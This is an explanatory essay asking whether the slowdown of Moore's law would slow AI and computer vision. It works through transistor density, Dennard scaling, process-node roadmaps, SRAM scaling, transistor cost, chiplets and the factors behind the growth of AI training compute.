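# Would the end of Moore's law slow AI and computer vision, and can researchers do anything about it?

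## Moore's law and the argument that its end would slow AI

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip computes by opening and closing many of them. The first microprocessor, the Intel 4004, had 2,300 transistors. Fifty years later, a leading chip had 54 billion, according to *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021). That is between 24 and 25 doublings, or about one every two years.

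Artificial intelligence has relied on this growing supply of transistors. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Training one means repeating simple arithmetic over many examples until those values give good answers. Computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, uses a lot of this arithmetic. The argument that an end to the doubling would slow AI depends on several steps, including that more transistors make more arithmetic possible and that more arithmetic produces better AI. "Moore's law" is also a loose name for several trends that diverged about twenty years ago.

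### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, made an argument about cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to have a defect that ruins it, and past some point the cost of the wasted chips outweighs the saving. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each component. In 1965 that number was about 50, and Moore estimated that it was doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

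According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. He admitted the rate was "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term, but saw no reason for it to change much within ten years.

*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) broke down the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 by source. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which multiply to 640 and leave a factor of about 100. Moore credited this remainder to cleverness in the design of devices and circuits, mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. He thought chips could keep getting larger and lines finer for years. But design improvements were nearly used up, because the best memory chips already packed their components about as closely as they could go, and he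 expected only one more factor of four from them. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

That is the version people now mean, and Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject adds the condition about cost: a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". (The 18 months that many people quote come from a separate forecast about chip performance by David House, an Intel executive.)

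Physics sets outer limits on transistor counts, such as the size of atoms, but it doesn't make the counts double. How fast the industry approaches those limits depends on engineering effort and on what customers will pay. For example, Moore revised the doubling time from one year to two in 1975 because one of three sources of growth had run low. The semiconductor industry also took his forecast as a target, which helped it come true.

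### Four trends under one name

People use "Moore's law" for at least four quantities. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. Cost per transistor is what a manufacturer spends to make one. Speed usually means clock frequency, the number of synchronized steps the circuits take per second. Energy per operation is the electricity a chip uses to do one piece of work.

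For a while all four improved together, so the loose usage did no harm. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (Rieger, 2019) separated them for general-purpose microprocessors in two periods. The table gives the improvement over two years. Some rows are the product of contributions that Rieger lists separately.

| Improvement every two years | 1995–2000 | 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|
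| Transistor density | 2.6× | 1.9× |
| Transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost | 2.3× | 1.4× |
| Clock frequency | 1.8× | about 0.9× |
| Switching events per joule of energy | 3.6× | 1.4× |

Anyone who looks only at density will conclude that Moore's law was in decent health in the 2010s. Anyone who looks at clock frequency will conclude that it was dead. A lot of the quarrelling over whether Moore's law has ended comes from people reading different rows. (The figures also leave out specialised chips, which Rieger thinks probably did far better on performance and power.)

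Chipmakers increase transistor density in generations called process nodes. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, for example, has nodes named N3 and N2. The numbers in these names used to refer to a physical size, but they no longer do.

### Dennard scaling and its end

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM explained the link between the four trends in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). They worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, κ, and raise the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts. The electric field inside the transistor stays the same, so the small transistor behaves like the large one at a lower voltage and current. The group built transistors at two scales, with κ = 5, and the measured curves nearly matched once rescaled.

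The consequence for a whole chip takes a few lines of arithmetic, which the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out with κ = 1.4, a typical figure for one generation:

- The same area holds κ² times as many logic gates, about twice as many.
- Each gate switches in 1/κ of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
- The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance (the charge that the circuit stores per volt) times voltage squared. Capacitance falls by κ and voltage squared by κ², so the energy falls by κ³, a factor of almost three.

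Power per unit of area is the number of gates in that area times the switching rate times the energy per switch, or κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1, so it stays constant as transistors shrink. This property, called Dennard scaling, means that a chip with twice the transistors, running 40% faster, needs no more power or cooling than its predecessor.

Industry followed the recipe only loosely, as Horowitz, Alon and colleagues acknowledge in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. For several years around 1990, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts while transistors shrank. Rieger finds that industry followed the recipe most closely from the early 1990s to the early 2000s, and suggests that this fast decade may have been the anomaly in the history of chips.

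Dennard scaling ended because of a problem that Dennard and colleagues had already described in their 1974 paper. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. Below the threshold voltage, where the transistor turns on, the current falls exponentially, but the steepness of the fall depends on temperature and not on the size of the device. Every cut in the threshold voltage therefore multiplies the leakage. The 1974 paper mentioned this mainly as a worry for memory chips, but by the early 2000s the leakage had become intolerable in processors too, and manufacturers all but stopped lowering the voltage. Transistors kept shrinking, so the heat per square centimetre rose. On Rieger's figures, it peaked in the mid-2000s at about 100 watts, compared with roughly 70 for the filament of a household light bulb. Past that point it is very hard to keep a chip from overheating, so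 designers gave up on faster clocks.

*Computing Beyond Moore's Law* dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2004, while Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, write that it began to slow markedly in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. "Around 2005" is a reasonable shorthand for a change that took several years, since voltage stalled before clock frequency did.

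Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* shows that a new generation of chips once performed 2.8 times as many switching events per joule as the last, enough to run twice as many transistors at 1.4 times the speed. Later generations only doubled the events per joule, so the extra transistors used up the whole gain and clock speed had to stay the same. Rieger's energy figure for 2010–2017 is lower still, and designers coped partly by slowing or switching off areas of the chip to prevent overheating, a practice called dark silicon.

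Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* illustrates the same point with two Intel processors, a Pentium 4 from 2004 with about 125 million transistors and the later 4790K with about 1.4 billion. The 4790K has eleven times as many transistors and draws less power, but its clock is only marginally faster. It reaches at most 4.4 gigahertz, while forecasters had once expected speeds near 30 gigahertz by 2010.

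Transistor density kept growing, and designers used the new transistors to add more processors that work in parallel. This helps only programs that can split their work. In an example from Hennessy and Patterson, a program that spends 1% of its time on steps that must run one after another runs only about 35 times faster on 64 processors. Neural networks are well suited to parallel processors because most of their arithmetic is multiplications and additions that can run at the same time. They run on accelerators, which are chips built for parallel arithmetic, such as the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally made for drawing 3-D scenes, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). The end of Dennard scaling therefore probably hurt AI less than it hurt most software.

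### Hardware, algorithms and how they multiply

AI researchers count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s is how many it does each second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

How much computation a laboratory can afford depends on price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, and on energy efficiency, the operations that the hardware does per joule. A hardware trend is a change over time in how much a dollar, a joule or a chip can compute, regardless of the program. Transistor density affects both price-performance and energy efficiency, but so do other factors. A better chip layout can raise price-performance at constant density, and a high price for the newest process node can limit price-performance even as density rises.

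AI can also improve through algorithmic progress, which is a reduction in the computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a given accuracy at naming the objects in photographs.

Suppose that training a vision model to some accuracy takes 10²⁰ operations, and that a dollar of hardware performs 10¹⁷ operations over its working life. Training then costs $1,000. A new chip that halves the cost per operation would reduce this to $500, and so would a new training method that needs half as many operations on the old chip. Using both would reduce it to $250, because the gains multiply. Nobody could tell from the final cost alone how much of the improvement came from the chip.

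Effective compute puts the two on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. A laboratory that doubles its training compute, using a method that needs half as much as the reference method did, has four times the effective compute. Written out,

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain,

and Moore's law bears directly on the middle term only. The formula does assume that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. Some don't. A scale-dependent improvement is one whose advantage grows with the amount of training compute, and in that case part of what looks like algorithmic progress rests on hardware after all.

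### The argument

With these terms in hand, the worry about Moore's law comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Growth in transistor density is slowing and will end.
2. The computing power available to AI grows mainly because density grows.
3. AI, and computer vision in particular, improves mainly because its computing power grows.
4. Better algorithms will not fill the gap.

Therefore the end of Moore's law would slow AI.

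Each premise could be false independently of the others. The first is uncertain because the answer depends on which chips are counted. Hennessy and Patterson compared Intel's microprocessors with Moore's 1975 forecast and found that they were about 15-fold short of it by 2018. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, from the same year, also included the largest chips from other makers, and its transistor counts still followed the exponential trend.

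The second premise is doubtful if computing power has other large sources, such as bigger budgets or chips that use their transistors better. An early hint that it does came from the abstract of a 2018 conference talk published by O'Reilly, which put the latest yearly gain in microprocessor performance at 3% and the growth in leading AI researchers' demand for training computation at tenfold a year. Faster general-purpose processors could not have met that demand. Higher transistor density could still have contributed a good deal through accelerators, so the figures don't disprove the premise, but they do mean it needs evidence.

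The third premise requires that vision would have improved much less with much less computing power. A correlation can't establish this, because computing power and accuracy in vision both rose for years, but so did the quantity of labelled images and the number of people working on the problem. The fourth premise requires algorithms to improve faster than they otherwise would have, by enough to replace what hardware stops contributing.

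The word "mainly" makes the premise stronger than the conclusion requires. If transistor density supplied only a quarter of the growth in AI's computing power, and nothing replaced it, AI would still slow down a little. But a slowdown too small to notice is hardly worth arguing about, and most of the disagreement is about how large the slowdown would be.

"Slow" is also ambiguous. It can mean that AI improves at a lower rate or that it stops improving, and the argument requires only the first. Suppose, hypothetically, that hardware price-performance doubles every two years, algorithms halve the computation they need every year, and spending stays flat. Effective compute then grows about 2.8-fold a year. If hardware price-performance stopped improving, effective compute would grow more slowly but still double every year. It would stop growing only if algorithms stopped improving too.

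## Is transistor density still growing?

Transistor density is still growing, but slowly. TSMC and Intel report that a full new process node now raises it by about 15 to 30%, whereas a node used to roughly double it. Energy per operation is improving faster than density. Cost per transistor has probably stopped falling much, but it is the hardest of the three to judge because chipmakers don't publish it.

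### The evidence for a slowdown

The most recent long-run evidence comes from a database of processors that the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at MIT have spent about two years building. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) writes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" and that the data through 2025 prove it. His graph compares the average number of transistors on a CPU, the general-purpose processor in most computers, for each year since 1975 with what it would have been if it had doubled every two years. The full database, which also covers GPUs, is due in November 2026.

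The graph shows transistors per chip, not per square millimetre. If companies chose to sell smaller CPUs, the count would grow more slowly even if density kept growing as before. The average across each year's CPUs can also fall below the old trend while the largest chips stay on it. This may be why Rupp's 2018 data, which included the largest chips, still followed that trend. A slowdown in density is therefore only one possible explanation for Koomey's result.

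New nodes also arrive less often than they used to, according to slides by Hennessy (2026), *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*. For 25 years the industry kept a shared roadmap for developing chips, but it gave that up about ten years ago because, Hennessy says, the job had become too hard.

### What each new node adds

Chipmakers quote density in two ways. Logic density covers the circuits that calculate, while TSMC's "chip density" covers a typical mixture of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) explains. SRAM (static random-access memory) is the fast memory on the chip, and analog circuits handle continuous signals, for example in the chip's external connections.

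The table below gives the gains the two companies claim. The figures for A16, A14 and A13 come from the roadmap article, the N3 figure from Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*, and the N3E figure from Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. The N2 figures come from a TSMC executive quoted in LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. Intel (2026) reports the results for its 18A node, and Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced technologies* gives the targets for 14A.

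| Node | Compared with | Production | Logic density | Chip density | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3 | N5 | late 2022 | 1.6–1.7× | – | – |
| TSMC N3E | N5 | late 2023 | – | 1.3× | – |
| TSMC N2 | N3 generation | late 2025 | – | 1.15× | 30% less |
| TSMC A16 | N2P | 2027 | – | 1.07–1.10× | 15–20% less |
| TSMC A14 | N2 | 2028 | 1.23× | 1.2× | 25–30% less |
| TSMC A13 | A14 | 2029 | 1.06× | – | – |
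| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | late 2025 | – | 1.3× | 38% less |
| Intel 14A | 18A | planned | – | 1.3× | 25–35% less |

TSMC's chip density will grow by a factor of 1.38 (1.15 × 1.2) from N3E in late 2023 to A14 in 2028. At that rate, it takes about ten years to double.

Over a decade, doubling every two years multiplies density by 2⁵ = 32, while a gain of 20% every two years multiplies it by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Intel's 30% would multiply it by about 3.7, but only if Intel managed a full node every two years.

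TSMC plans a new node for phones and laptops every year, but the in-between versions add very little density. TSMC (2026) announced that A13 will save 6% of the area of an A14 design, and that N2U, a version of N2 due in 2028, will have 2 to 3% denser logic than N2P. Intel's 18A-P has the same density as 18A. The 1.38 above already includes whatever the small steps between N3E and A14 contributed, so the more frequent releases don't make it unfair to compare that figure with the gain from an old full node.

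These are sellers' claims about sample designs, and real products can do better or worse. Still, the sellers have no reason to understate them.

### On-chip memory has nearly stopped shrinking

SRAM usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. AI chips carry a lot of SRAM because fetching a number from memory outside the chip takes much more time and energy than reading it from SRAM on the chip. The transistors in a cell must match each other closely, and random differences between them matter more as they get smaller, so designers can't shrink a memory cell as freely as they shrink logic.

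Bits&Chips reports that logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense at TSMC's N3 node, while the SRAM cell shrank by 5%. In the N3E version, the cell didn't shrink at all.

A 100 mm² chip with TSMC's mixture of circuits has 50 mm² of logic, 30 mm² of SRAM and 20 mm² of analog. If the analog part doesn't shrink, moving from N5 to N3 reduces the logic to about 30 mm² and the SRAM to 28.5 mm². The whole chip then takes up about 79 mm², so it is 1.27 times as dense overall, although its logic is 1.65 times as dense. That is close to the 1.3 in the table. Even if the logic took up no space, the SRAM and analog would still need 48.5 mm².

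Accounts of TSMC's N2 differ on whether the memory cell has started shrinking again. Tom's Hardware calls N2 a major breakthrough, with a cell of 0.0175 square micrometres, down from 0.021 on N3E. But IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) gives 0.021 for the cell in the densest memory blocks that TSMC and Intel each presented at a conference in February 2025. Both blocks hold 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, an improvement of 12% for TSMC and up to 23% for Intel.

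LaPedus also gives 0.021 for TSMC's N2 cell, and explains that density could still rise because TSMC shrank the supporting circuits around the cells. If that account is right, the N2 cell is as big as the N5 cell of 2020, and TSMC can't keep shrinking the surrounding circuits forever. The more favourable figure implies that the cell shrank by one sixth in five years. At Moore's pace, it would have shrunk to less than a fifth of its original size.

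A14 might do somewhat better. If logic density improves by 23% and density across the whole chip by 20%, SRAM and analog circuits together must improve by about 17%. But TSMC gives the whole-chip gain only as about 20%. If it were actually 15%, SRAM and analog circuits would improve by just 8%.

### Energy per operation

A chip that does the same work at the same speed with 30% less power does 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many operations per joule. By this arithmetic, N2 is 1.43 times as energy-efficient as the N3 generation, and A14 multiplies that by another 1.33 to 1.43. Together they roughly double efficiency by 2028, while density grows by only 38%. Intel's 18A improves efficiency by a factor of 1.61 in one node.

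That is far slower than in the late 1990s, but not much slower than the 1.4-fold growth every two years in Rieger's figures for 2010–2017.

Slow growth in density does make cooling easier. At a fixed clock speed, an N2 chip gives off about 0.8 times as much heat per square millimetre as its predecessor (1.15 times the density × 0.7 times the power per transistor). Designers can use this margin to run chips faster.

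They have also built much bigger processors that use more power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of Nvidia's GPUs for data centers. The design power of the best ones rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. *AMD CTO* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that Mark Papermaster, the technology chief of the chip designer AMD, expected accelerators to reach 1,600 watts by 2026 or 2027 and named power and cooling as the biggest limitations. Energy per operation is falling, but not fast enough to stop the total power of each processor from rising.

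### The physical limits

The gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off by controlling the current from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain. When the gate is very short, the drain's voltage pulls current through even when the transistor is switched off. At gate lengths of a few nanometres, electrons also tunnel from source to drain, a quantum effect that no gate voltage prevents. Gates at the newest nodes are still more than ten nanometres long, though the node names may suggest they are shorter.

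Engineers have held leakage down by wrapping the gate around more of the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. In older transistors, the gate lay on top of a flat channel. In the FinFET, which Intel introduced in 2011, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three sides. N2 and 18A use nanosheets, thin horizontal ribbons of silicon with the gate wrapped completely around them. (Intel calls its version RibbonFET.) The gate's better control of the channel allows a lower voltage, and stacking several ribbons in one transistor delivers the current of several fins in a smaller area. Because the gate now covers every side of the channel, later gains have to come from thinner channels or other materials.

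Wires are a separate problem, because a smaller transistor doesn't help much if the wires to it can't shrink too. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area, so halving both its width and its height quadruples the resistance of each millimetre. In very thin wires, electrons also scatter off the surfaces, which raises the resistance further. Higher resistance slows signals and lowers the supply voltage that reaches the transistors.

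Chipmakers also have to print all this. Leading nodes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength λ of 13.5 nanometres, and the narrowest line a machine can print in one pass is

line width = k × λ / NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process. Newer "High-NA" machines raise NA from 0.33 to 0.55, so for the same k they print lines 40% narrower. Intel plans to use them for 14A. TSMC has no plans to use them for any node through 2029. Its senior vice president Kevin Zhang called the technology very expensive and said his engineers keep finding gains without it, Tom's Hardware reports.

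A machine that prints finer lines already exists, but the leading contract chipmaker prefers not to use it. Money seems to be as much of a limit as physics, at least for the rest of this decade. The industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems has delayed wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033. It attributes the delay partly to better layouts and packaging, which reduce the need for narrow wires. The delay alone doesn't show whether density is levelling off or engineers are taking the easier gains first.

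### Is a transistor still getting cheaper?

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. By 2021 a leading factory cost as much as $20 billion. Transistors got cheaper for decades even as factory costs rose, because each wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, held so many more of them.

The arithmetic is simple enough:

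cost per transistor = cost of a wafer / working transistors on the wafer.

When a node doubled density, transistors got cheaper unless the cost of a wafer also doubled. N2 raises density by 15%, so its transistors are cheaper only if the cost of a wafer rises by less than 15%, assuming the share of working chips stays the same. A16 is 7 to 10% denser than N2P, and Tom's Hardware describes it as the more expensive process, so its transistors could easily cost more than N2P's. SRAM is affected even more, because a cell that doesn't shrink costs more whenever the price of a wafer rises.

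Some changes push costs down instead. In its 18A process, Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for the signal wires on the front, so they don't have to be as fine. Intel reports up to 42% fewer manufacturing steps at two of the lowest wiring layers, but claims only that this helps offset the cost of the extra layers on the back.

Designing a chip for a new node costs money too. Papermaster called the development of AMD's 2-nanometre chip "extremely expensive". Customers who move to A14 need new design tools and circuit designs, so TSMC also offers N2U and A13, which let them reuse most of what they have. Companies that sell millions of phones or very expensive AI chips can spread the design cost across their sales, but a small company may never recover it.

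There is no good public series of transistor costs. Rieger's figures show transistors per dollar still improving 1.4 times every two years, but they stop in 2017. Chip prices are a poor substitute for cost data in later years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of Nvidia's best data-center GPUs rose by 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, but that price also includes memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit. The density figures make it likely, though not certain, that cost per transistor is now roughly flat at the leading edge.

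If cost per transistor is flat, a chip with twice as many transistors costs about twice as much to make, so Moore's condition that the extra transistors add little cost no longer holds.

### Ways to fit in more transistors

Some proposals for extending Moore's law make a single layer of circuits denser. Others stack layers or just connect more silicon. All can produce a more powerful processor, but they affect cost very differently.

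Chipmakers are already making layers denser by using nanosheets and by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. Intel reports that moving the wiring makes a block of circuits 6 to 11% smaller. TSMC's A16, which is essentially N2P with power delivered from the back, is similarly 7 to 10% denser. If Intel's saving holds across a whole chip, 18A's density gain would have been only about 1.2 times without it, instead of 1.3 times. A manufacturer can move the power wiring to the back only once, so the next node will need some other source of improvement.

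Two-dimensional semiconductors, materials only one or a few atoms thick, might allow shorter gates because a gate can control such a thin channel more easily. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of the field, says Moore's law no longer governs how silicon transistors scale, but uses the law to measure how quickly the newer materials are catching up. The first microprocessor made from them had 115 transistors in 2017, and doubling every two years would give 1,840 by 2025. The best ones have roughly kept that pace. They have about as many transistors as the Intel 4004 had in 1971 and run at about a hundredth of the clock frequency of comparable silicon chips, so they won't restore growth in transistor density this decade.

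**Stacked transistors.** Logic circuits need two kinds of transistor, one that conducts when its input voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. Today they sit side by side. IBM and the Belgian research centre imec are among those working on building one directly on top of the other, a design called the complementary FET. It differs from a nanosheet transistor, where the stacked ribbons all belong to one device. Stacking the two transistors would ideally halve the area, though the connections between the levels use some of the space saved.

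Stacking raises the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip without making any layer denser. Going from one layer to two doubles the count, but the next doubling takes four layers and the one after that takes eight. Matching ten years of Moore's law by stacking alone would take 32 layers.

Some flash memory products stack well over a hundred layers. Manufacturers keep the cost down by etching one deep hole through many layers in a single step. Logic has a less regular structure and produces far more heat. Whether stacking lowers the cost of a logic transistor depends on how many manufacturing steps the layers can share. If each layer needs its own full set of steps, stacking saves little.

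**Stacked chips.** Manufacturers can also finish two chips separately and bond them together. TSMC plans to offer A14 chips stacked on A14 chips in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections between them per unit of area as in its N2 stacks. Stacking shortens the distance between processor and memory, which saves time and energy. But manufacturers still have to make each layer as a complete chip, and two layers at full power produce roughly twice as much heat to remove from the same footprint.

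**Chiplets.** A lithography machine can expose only about 850 mm² at a time, an area called the reticle limit. Nvidia's GPUs had grown close to this limit, so with its Blackwell generation in 2024 the company began joining two chips into one GPU, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. Chips used as parts of a larger processor are called chiplets.

Chiplets save some money because each defect ruins less silicon. Suppose a wafer has 0.1 defects per square centimetre, scattered at random. The chance that a chip of area A cm² has no defects is e^(−0.1A), which is 45% for a chip of 8 cm² and 67% for one of 4 cm². If the manufacturer tests the smaller chips before joining them and uses only the good ones, it discards about 33% of its silicon instead of 55%. The cost of connecting and packaging the chips offsets part of the saving.

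TSMC now makes chip packages with an area of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with room for about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. That would be 2.5 times the area in two years, which is faster than Moore's law. But the customer has to buy, power and cool 2.5 times as much silicon. Apart from the savings on defects, chiplets don't make transistors cheaper, and they don't make them denser. The number of transistors per package will still be growing quickly in 2028, mostly because customers are willing to pay for more silicon.

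### Dead, or another false alarm?

People have been announcing the end of Moore's law for a long time, and Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink* lists some of these announcements. Moore himself said in 2006 that it would end in the 2020s, and the MIT professor Charles Leiserson said in 2016 that it was over. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared it dead in 2022, and a few days later Intel's chief executive claimed the opposite. Both executives had a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia sells expensive processors whose improvement owes a lot to their design, while Intel's business depends partly on new process nodes.

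As recently as 2021, there was a strong case that warnings about the end of Moore's law were false alarms. Density at the leading node had doubled about every two and a half years for half a century. It kept growing after Dennard scaling ended and while EUV machines were years late. Engineers who gave good reasons around 2000 for an imminent end underestimated future density by a factor of hundreds. Given that record, a new warning deserves little weight unless it has better evidence than the old ones did.

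I think the better evidence has now arrived.

Chips on sale in late 2025 were at best about a third denser than Apple's M1 of 2020, and SRAM density has barely increased. Earlier warnings of a slowdown were forecasts, which engineers could prove wrong by finding new techniques. The low growth figures now come from manufacturers' own plans through 2029, which already include such techniques.

Logic is still getting denser, although it is fair to say that the doubling every two years has ended. Past false alarms about the end of Moore's law are a reason to doubt that density will stop growing altogether. High-NA machines are available to chipmakers willing to pay for them, and stacked transistors could provide at least one more large increase in density.

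In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI modelled GPU speed from transistor size and the number of cores. They assumed that transistors can't shrink past roughly the size of an atom. Under that assumption, they projected that GPU progress would stop between about 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

That period hasn't started yet, so the date is untested. The ceiling already looks too low for chips with specialised circuits. Nvidia's B300 of 2025 reaches 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that speed usually halves when the number of bits doubles. By that rule, the B300 would reach about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ in the 32-bit format that its matrix circuits use. Across all of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, 32-bit speed doubled every 1.67 years from 2007 to 2025, much faster than density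 was growing by the end of those years.

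## Where the growth in AI's computing power comes from

Most of the recent growth in AI's computing power has come from using more chips and running them for longer. About a quarter came from faster chips, and higher transistor density explains only part of that quarter. The second premise, that AI's computing power grows mainly because density grows, was roughly true until about 2010 but is false today. It may become more accurate again when companies can no longer raise AI spending so quickly.

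### The four factors of training compute

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time.

Peak FLOP/s is the speed the manufacturer advertises. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a chip reaches in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A 2023 essay in Asterisk magazine puts utilisation at 30 to 75% at best.

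AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognising objects in photographs, makes a convenient example. Its creators trained it on two GPUs for five to six days. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, gives each GPU a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s and assumes a utilisation of 33%. Five and a half days is 475,200 seconds, so the training compute was

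2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.33 × 475,200 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Amodei and Hernandez also counted the operations in the network directly and got almost the same total.

Because the four factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too. Transistor density mainly affects peak speed, but higher density can also increase the number of chips a laboratory can afford by making them cheaper.

### Before and after 2010

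According to OpenAI, the training compute of well-known AI systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, the pace of Moore's law. From 2012 to 2018 it doubled every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) examined a larger set of 123 systems and found three trends. The table converts each trend's doubling time into yearly growth.

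| Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Large-scale, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Moore's law, for comparison | 24 months | 1.4× |

The large-scale systems came from big companies and started with at least a hundred times more computing power than the regular trend. Earlier analyses put both groups on a single line, so the jump between them could look like very fast growth, which helps explain OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues aren't confident that the large systems form a separate group, but all their trends after 2010 are steeper than Moore's law.

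The computing power used in AI grew slowly before 2010 because researchers spent roughly the same amount on each leading system and relied on better hardware for any increase. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that computing power per dollar grew about as fast as computing power per chip in those decades, so the cost of running a leading neural network hardly changed. The second premise looks right for that period, although the evidence is thin. The trend to 2010 is based on 19 systems, and OpenAI aimed only to get the older values right to within a factor of ten.

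Part of the later acceleration came from moving neural networks from CPUs to GPUs, which at first made them 5 to 15 times faster and by 2012 more than 35 times faster. But a laboratory can make this switch only once. At the tenfold yearly growth that Thompson and colleagues report for 2012 to 2019, a 35-fold speedup equals about a year and a half's worth.

The rest came largely from using more machines. In computer vision, AlexNet took about 11 chip-days of training in 2012 (two GPUs for five and a half days). ResNeXt-101, an image classifier from 2017, used eight GPUs for more than ten days, or over 80 chip-days. NoisyStudent, a 2019 classifier, used about 1,000 of Google's TPUs for six days, or about 6,000 chip-days. From AlexNet to NoisyStudent, the number of chips rose about 500-fold while the training time barely changed. The TPUs were also much faster than AlexNet's GPUs, so total compute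 grew more than 500-fold.

OpenAI saw the same pattern across AI. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1 to 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. By 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs that were about five times as fast. Amodei and Hernandez concluded that computing power grew mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

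### What faster chips contribute

Epoch AI has split the growth since 2018 into its factors, using the models with the most training compute. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its estimates. Because the factors multiply, the last column shows each factor's share of the logarithm of total growth, excluding utilisation.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
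| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | |

Utilisation may have grown by another 10% a year, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models and left it out. Utilisation could become a little more important. Nvidia reported that better software alone sped up training on its existing A100 chips by as much as 2.5 times in two and a half years. But utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a laboratory that starts at 33% can at most triple its compute this way.

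If chips had stopped getting faster in 2018 and nothing else had changed, training compute would have grown 2.96-fold a year (4.17 / 1.41) instead of 4.17-fold. It would have doubled about every eight months instead of every six. Over five years it would have grown about 230-fold instead of 1,260-fold, and laboratories would have needed a little over a year and a half more to reach 1,260-fold.

The result depends somewhat on the data. Because Epoch lacks some of the figures for some models, the three factors multiply to only 3.65, and dividing this by 1.41 gives 2.6. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6 times a year, which also lowers the estimate of growth without better chips to about 2.6. Either way, without any improvement in chips, training compute would still have grown much faster than Moore's law.

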